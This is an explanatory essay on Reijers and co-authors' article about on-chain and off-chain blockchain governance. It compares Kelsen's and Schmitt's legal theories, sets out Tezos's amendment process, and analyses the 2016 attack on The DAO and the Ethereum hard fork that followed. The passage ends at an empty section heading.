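# "Now the Code Runs Itself": Reijers and co-authors on on-chain and off-chain blockchain governance

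## The article and its distinction between on-chain and off-chain governance

*Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018) is an article on the governance of blockchains, the shared digital ledgers that underlie Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Wessel Reijers wrote it with seven co-authors, including Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Liav Orgad. The philosophy journal *Topoi* published it online in December 2018 and in issue 40(4) in 2021. The authors ask how legal philosophy applies to communities that live under software rules, and whether such rules can sustain themselves with nobody in charge. They first compare a blockchain governed only by its own code to the legal order that the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen described, and ask whether the German jurist Carl Schmitt's criticism of Kelsen also applies to the blockchain. They then treat the 2016 attack on The DAO, a code-run investment fund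 on the Ethereum blockchain, as a "state of exception", Schmitt's term for an emergency in which someone suspends the normal legal order and decides what to do. Finally, they argue that on-chain governance is inherently vulnerable to private parties banding together and taking control.

### The technology

A blockchain is a ledger held in identical copies by many computers, called nodes, which check new entries against the rules. Participants can add records but cannot, in normal operation, change old ones. Entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it, which is a short string that a fixed formula computes from the earlier block's contents. De Filippi and McMullen (2018), in *Governance of Blockchain Systems*, show that changing the capital H in "Hello world" to a small h produces an entirely different hash. Anyone who alters an old record therefore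 breaks the match with every later block, and the other nodes ignore the altered copy. An attacker acting alone would in practice need to control more than half the network to rewrite the ledger.

Some node operators, called miners or validators, also propose or confirm new blocks. Their influence grows with the computing power they contribute (as in Bitcoin) or the tokens they hold (as in Tezos). The consensus protocol is the set of coded rules nodes use to decide which transactions and blocks are valid, and which chain to follow when two compete.

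Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, which the network executes as written. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses smart contracts to apply its rules and manage its funds. The DAO, with a capital T, was a particular fund organised this way.

No central operator can update every node, so a protocol change takes effect only as people install new software. In a soft fork, the new rules are compatible with the old ones, so nodes that have not upgraded still accept the new blocks. In a hard fork, the rules are incompatible and old software rejects the new blocks. If some operators then refuse to upgrade, the ledger splits into two chains with a shared history. Fischer and Valiente (2021), in *Blockchain governance*, point out that people use "hard fork" both for an actual split and for an upgrade that could have caused one but did not.

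### What counts as on-chain

Reijers and colleagues define on-chain governance as the rules and decision procedures that developers have encoded directly into the infrastructure of a blockchain system. The system also enforces these rules, which makes them hard to evade. A payment that exceeds the sender's balance, for example, never enters the ledger, whereas a driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine. Reijers and colleagues call this condition, in which the code binds every participant without exception, the "rule of code", a phrase they take from *Blockchain and the Law: The Rule of Code*, a 2018 book by De Filippi and Aaron Wright.

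Off-chain governance is everything else that might affect how the system runs or develops. Because this category is so wide, Reijers and co-authors divide it by origin. Endogenous rules are those the system's own community adopts, including its procedures for agreeing on protocol changes. Exogenous rules come from third parties and include national law, contracts, and technical standards.

In a footnote, Reijers and colleagues add that most blockchain systems rely on off-chain governance only in exceptional situations, such as a protocol change that improves a network or fixes a technical fault. "Exceptional" is an odd word for such changes. Bitcoin and Ethereum both have standing procedures for proposing them, which De Filippi and McMullen describe, and Reijers and colleagues themselves report that hard forks recur in Ethereum. In both networks, people routinely decide off-chain what the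 code will be, so their role in an emergency departs less from normal practice than the footnote implies.

Coded rules can also be layered. Some apply directly to transactions, while others set out how participants may change those rules, or even how they may change the procedure for changing them. Reijers and co-authors give Tezos as their example.

### Tezos and the rule for changing rules

Goodman (2014) proposed Tezos as a solution to the hard fork problem, the difficulty of getting a critical mass of users to move to a new protocol together. Tezos starts with a "seed protocol" that lets token holders approve amendments by a supermajority with a quorum, and they can also amend the amendment procedure itself.

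The procedure has since become more elaborate. According to Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process*, a full round takes about two and a half months, divided into five periods of roughly 14 days. Only delegates vote, and their votes count in proportion to the tokens they hold or that others have assigned to them. One delegate with 600,000 tokens therefore outweighs two with 100,000 each.

- In the proposal period, delegates submit the hash of a new protocol's source code, and the proposal with the most support advances if turnout is sufficient.
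- In the exploration period, they vote yea, nay or pass. Yea votes must exceed 80% of the yea and nay votes combined.
- During the cooldown nothing happens on-chain, while people test the code and argue about it.
- The promotion period repeats the vote on the same terms.
- The adoption period gives operators time to prepare, and at its end the new protocol takes over automatically with the next block.

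The quorum for the two yea-or-nay votes depends on past turnout, so a period of low turnout does not block all later change. If *p* is the running average of participation, the quorum is 0.2 + 0.5 × *p*. With average participation of 60%, half of all voting tokens must take part. The quorum ranges from 20% to 70%.

Tezos holders have used the amendment procedure to change the procedure itself. In 2019, according to Tezos' *History of amendments*, a proposal called Brest A won only 0.35% of the votes in the proposal period but advanced because it had no competitor. It then failed. The Babylon amendment, activated that October, revised the quorum formula and set a 5% threshold for leaving the proposal period. The next proposal, Carthage, reached 3.5% and did not advance. In February 2021 the Edo amendment added the adoption period. Before then, the development company Nomadic Labs explained,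 a new protocol went live one block, or about sixty seconds, after the vote closed, and some operators struggled to upgrade in time. The network activated its 21st upgrade on 30 June 2026 without a fork, according to Tezos' *15x Bandwidth, Better Rollup Governance* (2026).

So a coded rule of change can work for years, but it still depends on people outside the code, and not only during the cooldown. Companies write the proposals. Delegates vote on a hash, and if they approve one whose source code does not compile, activation fails on every node and the chain stops. Another vote could not repair it, because votes are recorded in blocks and the stopped chain produces none. The code also cannot stop operators from installing rival software. Goodman expects token holders to counter that danger by refusing to follow a developer who tries to bypass the vote, since they would take the attempt as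 a sign that the developer could not have won it.

### Sorting five rules

The categories are easier to grasp with concrete rules in them.

| Rule | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A node rejects a payment larger than the sender's balance | On-chain | The protocol contains the rule and every node applies it |
| Tezos delegates vote on an amendment | On-chain, at a higher layer | The protocol counts the votes and activates the result |
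| Developers agree on an upgrade at a meeting | Off-chain, endogenous | Members of the community decide, but their decision does not execute itself |
| An exchange's terms of service bar certain customers from trading | Off-chain, exogenous | A company imposes them by contract |
| A government sanction forbids dealings with an account | Off-chain, exogenous | A state imposes it by law |

The developers' meeting makes decisions off-chain that can become on-chain rules. De Filippi and McMullen report that Ethereum's core developers must unanimously accept a proposal before it joins the development plan, but this convention has no formal structure behind it and binds nobody. Once node operators install the result, it is an on-chain rule like any other.

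An exchange's terms are harder to classify than the table suggests. Reijers and colleagues list contractual agreements among the exogenous rules, but they also count exchanges among the private actors in the Ethereum community, so it is unclear whether those terms are imposed from outside. De Filippi and McMullen accept that the answer depends on which community one considers, and that the same rule can be endogenous for one group and exogenous for another.

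The sanction works through people and does not change the protocol. In De Filippi and McMullen's example, regulators could forbid every miner in their jurisdiction to process transactions from a given account. Those transactions would remain valid under the protocol, and a miner abroad could still include them. But if every miner complied, the account would be frozen in practice without any change to the code.

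### Broad and narrow uses of the term

Reijers and colleagues apply "on-chain governance" to any rule in the protocol, including the check on a single payment. Many other writers use the term much more narrowly. Allen and Berg (2020), in *Blockchain Governance*, illustrate it with EOS, Tezos and Dash, three blockchains that let certain stakeholders vote on changes. Fischer and Valiente likewise describe the main idea of on-chain governance as coded voting on software upgrades. They also distinguish governing a chain from using a chain to govern something else, as when the members of a DAO vote through smart contracts on how to spend the DAO's money.

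The difference affects what the article can prove. In the narrow sense, Ethereum had no on-chain governance in 2016, because its protocol included no vote on changes to itself. The DAO did have coded voting, but its investors voted on which projects to fund. A reader who holds to the narrow sense could fairly object that the attack on The DAO did not test on-chain governance of a blockchain. The broad sense makes the case relevant, but the evidence still comes from Ethereum, while the authors present Tezos as a realisation of Kelsen's ideal. Tezos has the amendment vote that Ethereum lacked, so it may not share Ethereum's weaknesses.

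De Filippi had divided governance differently a few months earlier in *Code Is Law*, a 2018 column for the news site CoinDesk. The column contrasts governance *by* the infrastructure (the hard-coded rules of a technical platform) with governance *of* the infrastructure (the social and institutional forces that shape the platform from outside). Both kinds have endogenous and exogenous rules, so on-chain governance is only the endogenous part of governance by the infrastructure. The exogenous part includes TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet, which bind a blockchain's users as code even though the blockchain's community did not write them.

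In the *Topoi* article, Reijers and co-authors class all exogenous rules as off-chain governance, which puts technical standards such as TCP/IP in the same category as statutes. De Filippi's version seems more exact, because it separates who made a rule from how the rule takes effect. People can disobey a statute and wait to see whether a court acts, but an application must follow the rules of the network layer beneath it. The DAO's smart contracts, for example, ran on Ethereum. For the fund, Ethereum's protocol was both coded and exogenous, and the fund's own procedures could not alter it.

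(Allen and Berg use the same pair of words for yet another division. For them "endogenous" covers only the bargaining power that the consensus mechanism itself creates, which would make a Tezos amendment vote exogenous.)

### The two questions

Reijers and colleagues use this distinction to ask whether a community should change the rules of its blockchain from the inside or from the outside, and whether the system should contain a mechanism for changing its own governance. Fischer and Valiente report that advocates of coded voting say off-chain decisions create hidden hierarchies, in which a few people settle matters by phone or at conferences. Many in the Bitcoin community object to coded voting because they regard any change to the consensus rules as human interference with something that should stay fixed, and a built-in vote makes that interference easier.

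The other question, which is theoretical and normative, is whether coded rules could and should replace human judgment in decision-making. De Filippi and McMullen note that coded rules are predictable and that anyone can audit how they produced a result. But such rules work badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and a malicious party can exploit a design flaw because the code will execute it. Human rules are vague and easier to sidestep, but the vagueness lets people adapt them when a strict application would be unjust. De Filippi and McMullen favour a mixture of the two. Reijers and colleagues take the question to legal philosophy, where Kelsen and Schmitt had debated a version of it long before smart contracts existed.

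## Kelsen, Schmitt and the argument that code cannot govern alone

Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt argued about law and sovereignty in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the First World War and the Nazi takeover. Kelsen thought jurists could explain a legal order without placing any person above it. Schmitt thought that such a person always exists, and that emergencies reveal who it is. Reijers and colleagues build their case on this dispute. They do not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

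1. In Kelsen's legal order, a rule is valid because someone made it in the authorised way, whatever its content, and no person stands above the rules.
2. A blockchain that runs only on its own code has the same structure.
3. Rules work only in a normal situation. When an emergency ends that situation, someone has to decide what to do, and the existing rules cannot settle the decision.
4. An order that rests only on correct procedure contains no shared idea of the common good, so private groups combine to supply one.
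5. In an emergency, such a group can therefore take control of a blockchain, although the system rests on the principle that nobody may impose their will on the community.

### Kelsen's basic norm

Kelsen was a legal positivist: he held that a law is valid because of how people made it, not because it is just. By "norm" he meant a rule about what someone ought to do, and by "valid" he meant binding. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from his *Pure Theory of Law*, he states that a legal norm may have any content at all.

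Kelsen starts from the distinction between what is and what ought to be. Even if God issued the Ten Commandments on Mount Sinai, that fact obliges nobody unless people ought to obey God. He concludes that only another norm can validate a norm.

Kelsen's main example is a hanging, which counts as an execution and not a murder because a court ordered it. The court's order is valid because it applies a criminal statute, the statute is valid because the legislature passed it, and the legislature has its power from the constitution. That constitution may owe its validity to an earlier one, but the chain has to stop at a first constitution, which no higher legal authority enacted. Anyone who treats these acts as law therefore presupposes one more norm, the basic norm: "One ought to behave as the constitution prescribes."

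Kelsen adds that a legal order stays valid only while people generally obey and apply it. Their obedience is necessary for the law to bind them, but it is not the reason the law does so, just as people need food to live but food is not the same thing as life.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected to Kelsen's theory that the valid norms of one system need not all derive from a single basic norm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* reports. A blockchain may fit Kelsen's theory better than a state does on this point, because its protocol holds the coded rules in one place.

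### From theft to blocks

Eric Voegelin, a doctoral student of Kelsen's, condensed the pure legal rule into a formula in 1927, which Reijers and colleagues reproduce:

If Mh + E (or Mu + E), then Z => M

| Symbol | Meaning | In a case of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Mh | A person does something | Someone takes another person's bicycle |
| Mu | A person fails to do something | Not needed here; a parent who leaves a child unfed would be an example |
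| E | An event that usually results from the behaviour | The owner loses the bicycle |
| Z | The official authority | The police and the courts |
| => | The direction of enforcement | They turn their coercive powers on someone |
| M | The person who behaved this way | The thief |

The plus sign means that both conditions must hold. If someone takes the bicycle and the owner loses it, the authorities act against the taker. The taker's conduct matters only as the trigger for official action. In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen likewise calls law coercive because its rules provide for sanctions in specific cases. He treats whether the threat deters anyone as a separate question about the law's efficacy.

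Reijers and colleagues infer that a precise definition of theft leaves officials little room for personal judgment, and that who makes the laws does not matter as long as the process of making and enforcing them works.

Similarly, a Bitcoin node adds a block because the block passes a mathematical test, regardless of who is paying whom or for what. Reijers and colleagues accordingly rewrite the basic norm for blockchains as "one ought to behave as the consensus protocol prescribes". Participants presuppose this norm when they treat the protocol as authoritative; the protocol itself does not contain it. Crepaldi (2020), in *The Authority of Distributed Consensus Systems*, gives some support to the assumption that participants treat it as authoritative. He argues that people adopt blockchains because they see in them a valid claim to authority. In his account, this authority is "algorithmic"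 and does not fit any of the sociologist Max Weber's three types (traditional, charismatic and rational-legal).

However, the comparison relies on two different senses of "valid". For Kelsen, a valid norm is one that people ought to follow, whereas a valid block is one that has passed a test. Passing a test is a fact, and Kelsen's theory starts from the claim that facts alone cannot create obligations. His legal order is also less mechanical than the comparison suggests, because a judge who sentences a thief creates a new norm for that case, while a node only checks whether a block conforms to existing rules.

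### Rules that nobody can break

Coded rules also differ from Kelsen's norms because users cannot disobey them. Following Kelsen and the philosopher Hermann Cohen, Crepaldi gives the form of a legal norm as "If A, then B ought to follow". In a program the "ought" disappears, and if A happens, B happens too.

Kelsen thought this difference decisive. In his view, a norm that commands what must happen anyway by a law of nature is meaningless, and a rule that nobody can violate is not a norm. By that standard, the check on an overspent payment is not a norm, because nobody can violate it. In a footnote, Reijers and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's remark that regulation in real space depends on the cooperation of the people who live under it, whereas code can enforce its control directly. They take this as support for treating code as law, but it seems to count against comparing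 code with law as Kelsen understood it.

Part of the comparison holds, because the people who run nodes can break the rules. They can install different software or build on blocks that everyone else rejects, but they are penalised for it. *Governance in Blockchain Technologies & Social Contract Theories* (Reijers, O'Brolcháin and Haynes, 2016) describes how a miner who departs from the consensus ends up on a chain that represents no value. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, calls this "recursive punishment".

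Kelsen would therefore recognise "one ought to run the agreed protocol" as a norm, since operators can violate it and others can penalise them. But no program can oblige anyone to run it, so this norm is outside the code. The part of a blockchain that most resembles Kelsen's legal order is the human practice that keeps the protocol in force, which is off-chain by the *Topoi* article's definitions. Kelsen's theory thus implies that code cannot govern alone.

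### Schmitt's machine

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt complained that jurists had come to treat legal rules like laws of nature, which apply without exception. Earlier thinkers had imagined God as an engineer who stood outside the world but controlled it like a great machine, and they had imagined the sovereign in the same way. Modern legal theory had pushed the engineer aside, Schmitt wrote, and "the machine now runs by itself." The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus adapted this line to title his essay on Schmitt, Hobbes and Kelsen, *Now the Machine Runs Itself* (1994), and Reijers and colleagues changed "machine" to "code" for their own title.

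The line is unfair to Kelsen, who carefully separated legal validity from natural necessity. It describes software much better, so Schmitt's criticism may apply to blockchains even where the comparison with Kelsen fails.

Schmitt's criticism starts from the claim that legal norms presuppose a normal situation and that nobody can apply them to chaos. A coup, war, natural disaster or financial crash can end the normal situation, and someone then has to decide that it has ended and what to do. Schmitt defines the sovereign as whoever makes that decision. The sovereign's authority is in principle unlimited, because the decision suspends the laws that would have limited it. In his view, a parliament cannot be sovereign in this sense, because its members can always postpone a decision by talking.

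Reijers and colleagues break the emergency down into three decisions that a government takes:

- It recognises an emergency that requires it to suspend the legal order.
- It reveals that certain people or bodies hold powers the original order did not give them. A court martial that tries civilians is an example.
- It ends the emergency and lays down the order that will follow.

Their modern examples include Detroit's financial crisis, in which a Michigan law allowed an emergency manager to give binding orders to elected officials.

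The historical example is article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which gave the president emergency powers. Reijers and colleagues, following the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, treat the president's use of it as the start of Germany's change from a parliamentary democracy to a totalitarian state. Dyzenhaus (2015) explains in *Kelsen, Heller and Schmitt* that Schmitt agreed with the article's premise that a president must sometimes act as sovereign, but thought it foolish to set legal limits on a discretion that no law could limit.

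### Using Schmitt without endorsing him

Schmitt became a leading legal voice of the Nazi regime and was an avowed antisemite. Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?*, note that no other legal scholar with such a record is so widely read and cited today. They think his ideas may still deserve study, though in the same collection the political theorist Ewa Atanassow warns that Schmitt helped bring on constitutional crises as well as diagnosing them. Reijers and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not accept his critique, but they use it as a challenge that anyone trying to build a positivist order should be able to meet.

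That is a reasonable policy for the claim about emergencies, since one can ask who decides in a crisis without wanting a dictator to do it. The claim about the common good is harder to detach from Schmitt's politics. Schmitt held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that in the age of nation states this distinction requires a homogeneous people. He had this homogeneity in mind when he complained that liberal procedure has no substance. Reijers and colleagues adopt his complaint but leave open what the substance should be.

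Reijers and co-authors name one candidate for future research, the "ethical fundamental principles of law" of Hermann Heller, a third participant in the Weimar debate. Heller agreed with Schmitt that someone must make the final decision. According to Dyzenhaus, Heller also insisted that the decider's office is entirely a creation of law, and that principles of legality constrain how the decider may use it.

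### Can a rule name the person who decides?

Kelsen's answer to Schmitt was that when two norms seem to conflict, a higher norm gives an official the power to make a binding decision. On this view, the law creates sovereignty, and the person who decides in an emergency is an official with unusual powers.

Reijers and colleagues concede much of this. Positive law can specify who gains authority in an emergency, how to balance the powers of different agencies, and how long the emergency may last. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 and lifted it two years later, although a new counterterrorism law led some commentators to call the emergency permanent. As they present him, Schmitt replies that emergency laws operate outside the original legal order and that the decision to declare an emergency is personal. The personal nature of the decision proves little, because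 a judge's choice of sentence is also personal and does not make the judge sovereign. The French and Weimar cases suggest that legal limits on emergency power sometimes hold and sometimes fail, a weaker conclusion than Schmitt's.

Code is less able than law to deal with unforeseen events. A constitution can let an official interpret a phrase such as "danger to public order", while a program needs conditions that programmers can specify in advance. A coded vote helps by giving people an authorised way to respond to something new, but it has to be fast enough, and a voting round in Tezos takes months.

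### The hard fork as a revolution

Reijers and colleagues leave out Kelsen's account of revolution. He uses the term for any change to a constitution that the constitution does not allow, whether a mass movement or a few members of the government carry it out. If people come to obey the new constitution, jurists begin to presuppose a new basic norm, but if people do not obey it, the same acts count as treason under the old one. Most ordinary statutes survive a successful revolution with the same content, but their validity then comes from the new constitution.

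A contested hard fork closely resembles this. Developers publish rules that the old protocol does not authorise, and the result depends on how many operators adopt them. Old ledger entries survive because the new software accepts them. If few operators upgrade, the rest reject the new blocks as invalid.

Kelsen describes one order replacing another, but a fork can leave both protocols in force, each with its own followers, which is closer to a secession. Such a split is also hard to reconcile with Schmitt's account, because two groups have made opposite decisions and neither has imposed its decision on the other.

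The other difficulty is what to count as the constitution. If it is the protocol alone, every hard fork is a revolution, even a routine bug fix that everyone wants. But Kelsen accepts that custom, as well as legislation, can create a constitution. If the constitution includes the community's customary way of agreeing on upgrades, routine forks are amendments, and only a fork that breaks with custom is revolutionary. This reading is more plausible, and it again places the constitution partly outside the code.

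Kelsen therefore better explains what a hard fork does to the rules. He does not address who started the fork, because he considers that legally irrelevant. But anyone worried about power in a blockchain will want to know who did, so Schmitt's question still matters even if one rejects his theory of law.

### Private groups and the missing common good

According to Schmitt, Kelsen's positivism equates legitimacy (whether a legal order is justified) with legality (whether its rules are formally valid). People who live under such an order cannot appeal to a shared idea of the common good, only to procedures, such as debate and voting, through which they might agree on one. Private participants therefore band together to supply the content. In a liberal democracy they use freedom of association, assembly and enterprise to form corporate lobbies, trade unions and civil society organisations.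 Schmitt thought this growth of private power was unavoidable, and most dangerous in an emergency, when someone has to act for the whole community.

Reijers and colleagues find the same pattern in blockchains. If a correct ledger is by definition a legitimate one, the community has no common standard for calling a correct entry wrong. Users, miners, exchanges and foundations then compete to set the standard, and in a crisis one of them may act as sovereign. Reijers and colleagues argue that this happened after the attack on The DAO.

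Reijers, O'Brolcháin and Haynes had reached a similar place two years earlier without any help from Schmitt. Their 2016 article compares blockchains with three theories of the social contract, the agreement by which free individuals might justify having a government:

- Thomas Hobbes thought people would submit to an absolute sovereign to escape a war of all against all. A blockchain enforces its rules just as absolutely on those who join. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, it cannot kill anyone or change the rules at will.
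- Jean-Jacques Rousseau placed sovereignty in the people as a whole. He distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the "will of all", which is only the sum of what individuals want.
- John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A blockchain treats users alike whoever they are, but it records unequal holdings from the start, and it has no public office from which anyone could redistribute them.

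Reijers, O'Brolcháin and Haynes argue that a blockchain produces only what Rousseau called the will of all, because its design contains no common interest beyond helping individuals make contracts with each other. They also argue that miners could unite and take control of the system, much as Rousseau feared that elected representatives would usurp the people's sovereignty. The later *Topoi* article repeats the point about Rousseau in a footnote and uses Schmitt to explain why such a takeover should be expected.

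This step goes further than the theory supports. Kelsen separated validity from justice so that people could recognise a law as valid and still condemn it. His theory of validity omits the common good, but a community living under valid laws can still have an idea of one. Bitcoin and Ethereum users, for example, hold strong views about what their networks are for. Whether private groups capture a blockchain depends on how concentrated power is and how hard it is to leave, and legal philosophy cannot measure either.

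### Hart's alternative

A less dramatic diagnosis draws on the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described a legal system in *The Concept of Law* as a union of two kinds of rule. Primary rules govern what people do, and secondary rules allow people to identify and change the primary rules and settle disputes about them. In *Why blockchains need the law*, Crepaldi (2019) argues that most blockchains struggle to evolve and to cope with unforeseen problems because they lack secondary rules.

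In *Why do public blockchains need formal and effective internal governance mechanisms?*, Yeung and Galindo Chacon (2019) test public blockchains against each of Hart's requirements, using Bitcoin and Ethereum as their main examples.

A *rule of recognition* identifies which primary rules are in force. Bitcoin's closest equivalent is the convention that the longest chain is authoritative. Yeung and Galindo Chacon deny that this is a rule. Bitcoin's designer expected miners to follow the longest chain out of self-interest, but some have maintained shorter chains because they believed in them.

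A *rule of change* specifies how to alter the primary rules. Blockchains have strict rules for adding to the ledger but, in most cases, no formal rule for changing the protocol. When researchers found a security flaw in an Ethereum upgrade called Constantinople, senior developers agreed on a conference call to pause it. The decision was sensible, but no rule authorized them to make it.

A *rule of adjudication* determines who settles disputes. It can be needed even where nobody can break the code, because people can still disagree about whether the code expresses what they meant by it. After the attack on The DAO, most participants saw a theft, a minority saw only a program running as written, and no official body could rule on the question.

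This account explains much of what Schmitt's does, and it covers ordinary problems as well as catastrophes. Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*, points out that smart contracts will have gaps because people write them. In ordinary business law, default rules fill the gaps in an incomplete contract, but on a blockchain the law has no point at which to step in. Filling such a gap requires a default rule or an arbitrator, and it would be absurd to invoke a sovereign to do it.

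If Schmitt is right, better procedures only postpone the moment when someone has to act outside them, whereas on the Hartian critics' view a community can write the missing rules. Tezos already has one of these, a coded rule of change, so the general charge that public blockchains lack such a rule fits it poorly. It still has no court. Its delegates could perhaps pass an amendment reversing a particular payment, but they would be legislating about a single case, and the people on the losing side might be among the voters.

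Yeung and Galindo Chacon predict that without effective secondary rules public blockchains will remain a marginal technology for hobbyists. That does not follow from their diagnosis, since people may value a network for reasons unrelated to its dispute procedures. Their account of what makes a secondary rule work is more convincing. Hart held that officials must accept the rule of recognition as a common standard and criticise one another for departing from it. Developers who write a voting procedure into a protocol still depend on the losers' willingness to accept the result, which they cannot code.

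## The test case: the 2016 attack on The DAO and the Ethereum fork

A small blockchain company called Slock.it wrote The DAO's code, which was about 900 lines long. People bought tokens in the fund with ether, Ethereum's currency, and would vote on its investments in proportion to the tokens they held. The sale ran for 28 days from 30 April 2016. Reijers and colleagues put the proceeds at about US$150 million.

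Quinn DuPont, who studied the fund's online community for a chapter in Campbell-Verduyn's *Bitcoin and Beyond* (2018), reports that three cryptocurrency researchers listed eight security risks on 26 May and called for a moratorium. In early June programmers found a flaw that would let an attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly. Slock.it announced on 12 June that no funds were at risk. It was preparing a repair but could not install it on its own. After a proposed two-week review, the token holders had to vote for the upgrade and Ethereum's miners had to accept it. The attack came on 17 June, five days after Slock.it's announcement.

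### How the flaw worked

Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker. Its withdrawal function has three steps:

1. Look up the caller's balance.
2. Send the caller that amount.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

The caller can be another smart contract, and on Ethereum a contract that receives a payment can run its own code before the sender's code continues. The attacker writes a contract that responds to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The fund has not yet reached step 3, so when it checks the balance again, the balance is still 10.

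| Request | Balance the fund finds | Total paid out | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

If the attacker stops there, the fund finishes the three pending requests and sets the balance to zero three times. The attacker has taken 30 ether but was entitled to only 10. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented this, because the balance would already have been zero when the second request arrived.

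The vulnerable function in The DAO was "split", which let investors leave the fund by moving their share into a new "child" DAO. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker had called "split" from inside "split" and collected ether many times in a single transaction. The child DAO had its own waiting period, so the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days.

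### Five weeks of argument

DuPont reports that within hours, a member of the Ethereum Foundation, which develops Ethereum's main software, gathered the key developers in a private Slack channel. They asked the major exchanges to halt trading in ether so that the attacker could not sell. Some resisted before giving in. Friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move the rest of the money to safety, according to the research blog Hacking Distributed (2016).

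The community had three main options:

- It could do nothing. Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would then lose between 30% and 100% of their money.
- A soft fork would freeze the attacker's ether for good, and investors would get back 0.70 ether for each one they had put in from the money the friendly hackers had rescued.
- A hard fork would move all the money, including the attacker's share, into a contract that paid refunds.

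People who wanted to do nothing argued that code is law. Someone claiming to be the attacker made the same argument in an open letter, quoting the fund's terms, which gave its code final authority. Opponents of a hard fork also called it a bailout for core developers who had invested heavily in The DAO. Supporters of the fork replied that people should have final authority over software, and that acting promptly would keep regulators away.

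The developers tried the soft fork first and improvised a vote among miners. Every Ethereum block has a "gas limit", a cap on the computation it may contain, which miners can nudge up or down. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that miners who favoured the soft fork would push the limit down from 4.7 million, while those who did nothing counted as opposed. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, every miner running the updated software would start blocking withdrawals, including those who had voted against.

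Two days before the deciding block, Hacking Distributed described a flaw in the soft fork. Miners normally collect a fee for each computation, even if it fails. Under the soft fork, someone could send them a long computation that ended with a forbidden call to the attacker's DAO. Miners would have to run it, then discard the transaction and its fee, so anyone could clog the network at almost no cost. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, therefore suggested voting against the soft fork until someone found a better solution, and the fork never took effect.

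The remaining options were a hard fork or no action. On 15 July, *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the Foundation's specification for a hard fork. At block 1,920,000, all ether in a list of accounts would move to a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. A poll of ether holders would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's version of the Ethereum software, adopted the fork by default.

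The fork took place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), published that day. The new software added a transfer that no account holder had signed. The earlier transactions remained on the ledger, although people often say that the fork erased the attack.

A minority kept following the old rules, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they called themselves "a community of sovereign individuals" and pledged to keep the original blockchain free from censorship and outside interference.

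### Checking the figures

| Figure | Reijers and colleagues | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | US$150 million | DuPont: about US$250 million, or 11,994,261 ether |
| Ether drained | 3.6 million, worth US$55 million, about 30% of the fund | DuPont: 3,689,577, about 30%; Hacking Distributed: worth about US$53 million |
| Miners who joined the fork | 89% | Buterin: roughly 85% on the day; DuPont: a majority |

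The two dollar totals for money raised probably reflect different exchange rates, since the amounts in ether agree and the totals imply prices of about $12.50 and $21 per ether.

The 89% figure is less certain, because Reijers and colleagues give no source for it. They also write that the miners "voted", although miners actually chose whether to join the hard fork by which version of the software they ran. The difference between 85% and 89% hardly matters, but neither number measures approval of the fork. For example, the mining pool ethpool polled its members, and 65% of the votes were against the fork. It announced that it would join anyway, because all the other major pools were joining and it did not want to risk its members' income on a chain that would probably be abandoned.

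The poll of ether holders was also a weak measure of opinion. Reijers and colleagues, citing Santos's 2018 master's thesis, *The DAO*, report that the count took place within 12 hours of the poll's opening and covered only 5% of ether holders. The 5% figure is probably a share of all ether, since nobody can count the people behind pseudonymous accounts. A turnout that low would fall far short of the quorum for a Tezos amendment.

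### Was it a state of exception?

Reijers and colleagues find four parallels with Schmitt's state of exception. The first is a breakdown of normality, in which a single attacker redistributed the fund's money and caused something like a financial crisis. Normality certainly ended for The DAO, but less clearly for Ethereum. Buterin wrote on the first day that Ethereum itself was "perfectly safe". By DuPont's figures, the fund held about 14% of all ether, and the attacker took a little over 4% of the total. DuPont nevertheless describes an existential crisis for the whole platform. Someone had to judge how serious the situation was because no rule in the protocol could, and this supports Schmitt better than the comparison with a financial crisis does.

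Reijers and colleagues also argue that neither the protocol nor any accepted off-chain process could resolve the situation. Strictly speaking, the protocol did resolve it, in the attacker's favour, but had no way to reach a different result. The method people eventually used, a hard fork, was also familiar, since developers had published hard forks before and operators had installed them. Only the purpose was new, because earlier hard forks had dealt with technical matters and this one settled a political and moral dispute about who should have the money.

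Someone must also declare an exception, and Reijers and colleagues say this happened in the closed channel where developers planned how to approach the exchanges. But the developers could only ask the exchanges to halt trading, and some at first refused. Halting trading also didn't suspend any rule of the protocol. On the same day, Buterin publicly proposed the soft fork and told miners to run it if they agreed with it.

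The last parallel, that the hard fork created a new legal order, seems exaggerated. The fork made one transfer, from a fixed list of accounts, at one block, which is closer to a special act of parliament than to a new constitution. But it did change what ether holders could expect, because they now knew that a large enough majority could move money without its holder's signature.

Reijers and colleagues concede two differences. Ethereum had no emergency rules specifying who could act, with what powers or for how long, and it had no public offices, such as a president or a judge. The lack of emergency rules hardly weakens their case, since Schmitt thought such rules could not bind the sovereign. The lack of offices weakens it more, because nobody in Ethereum held a position from which to give orders.

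### The case against the developers

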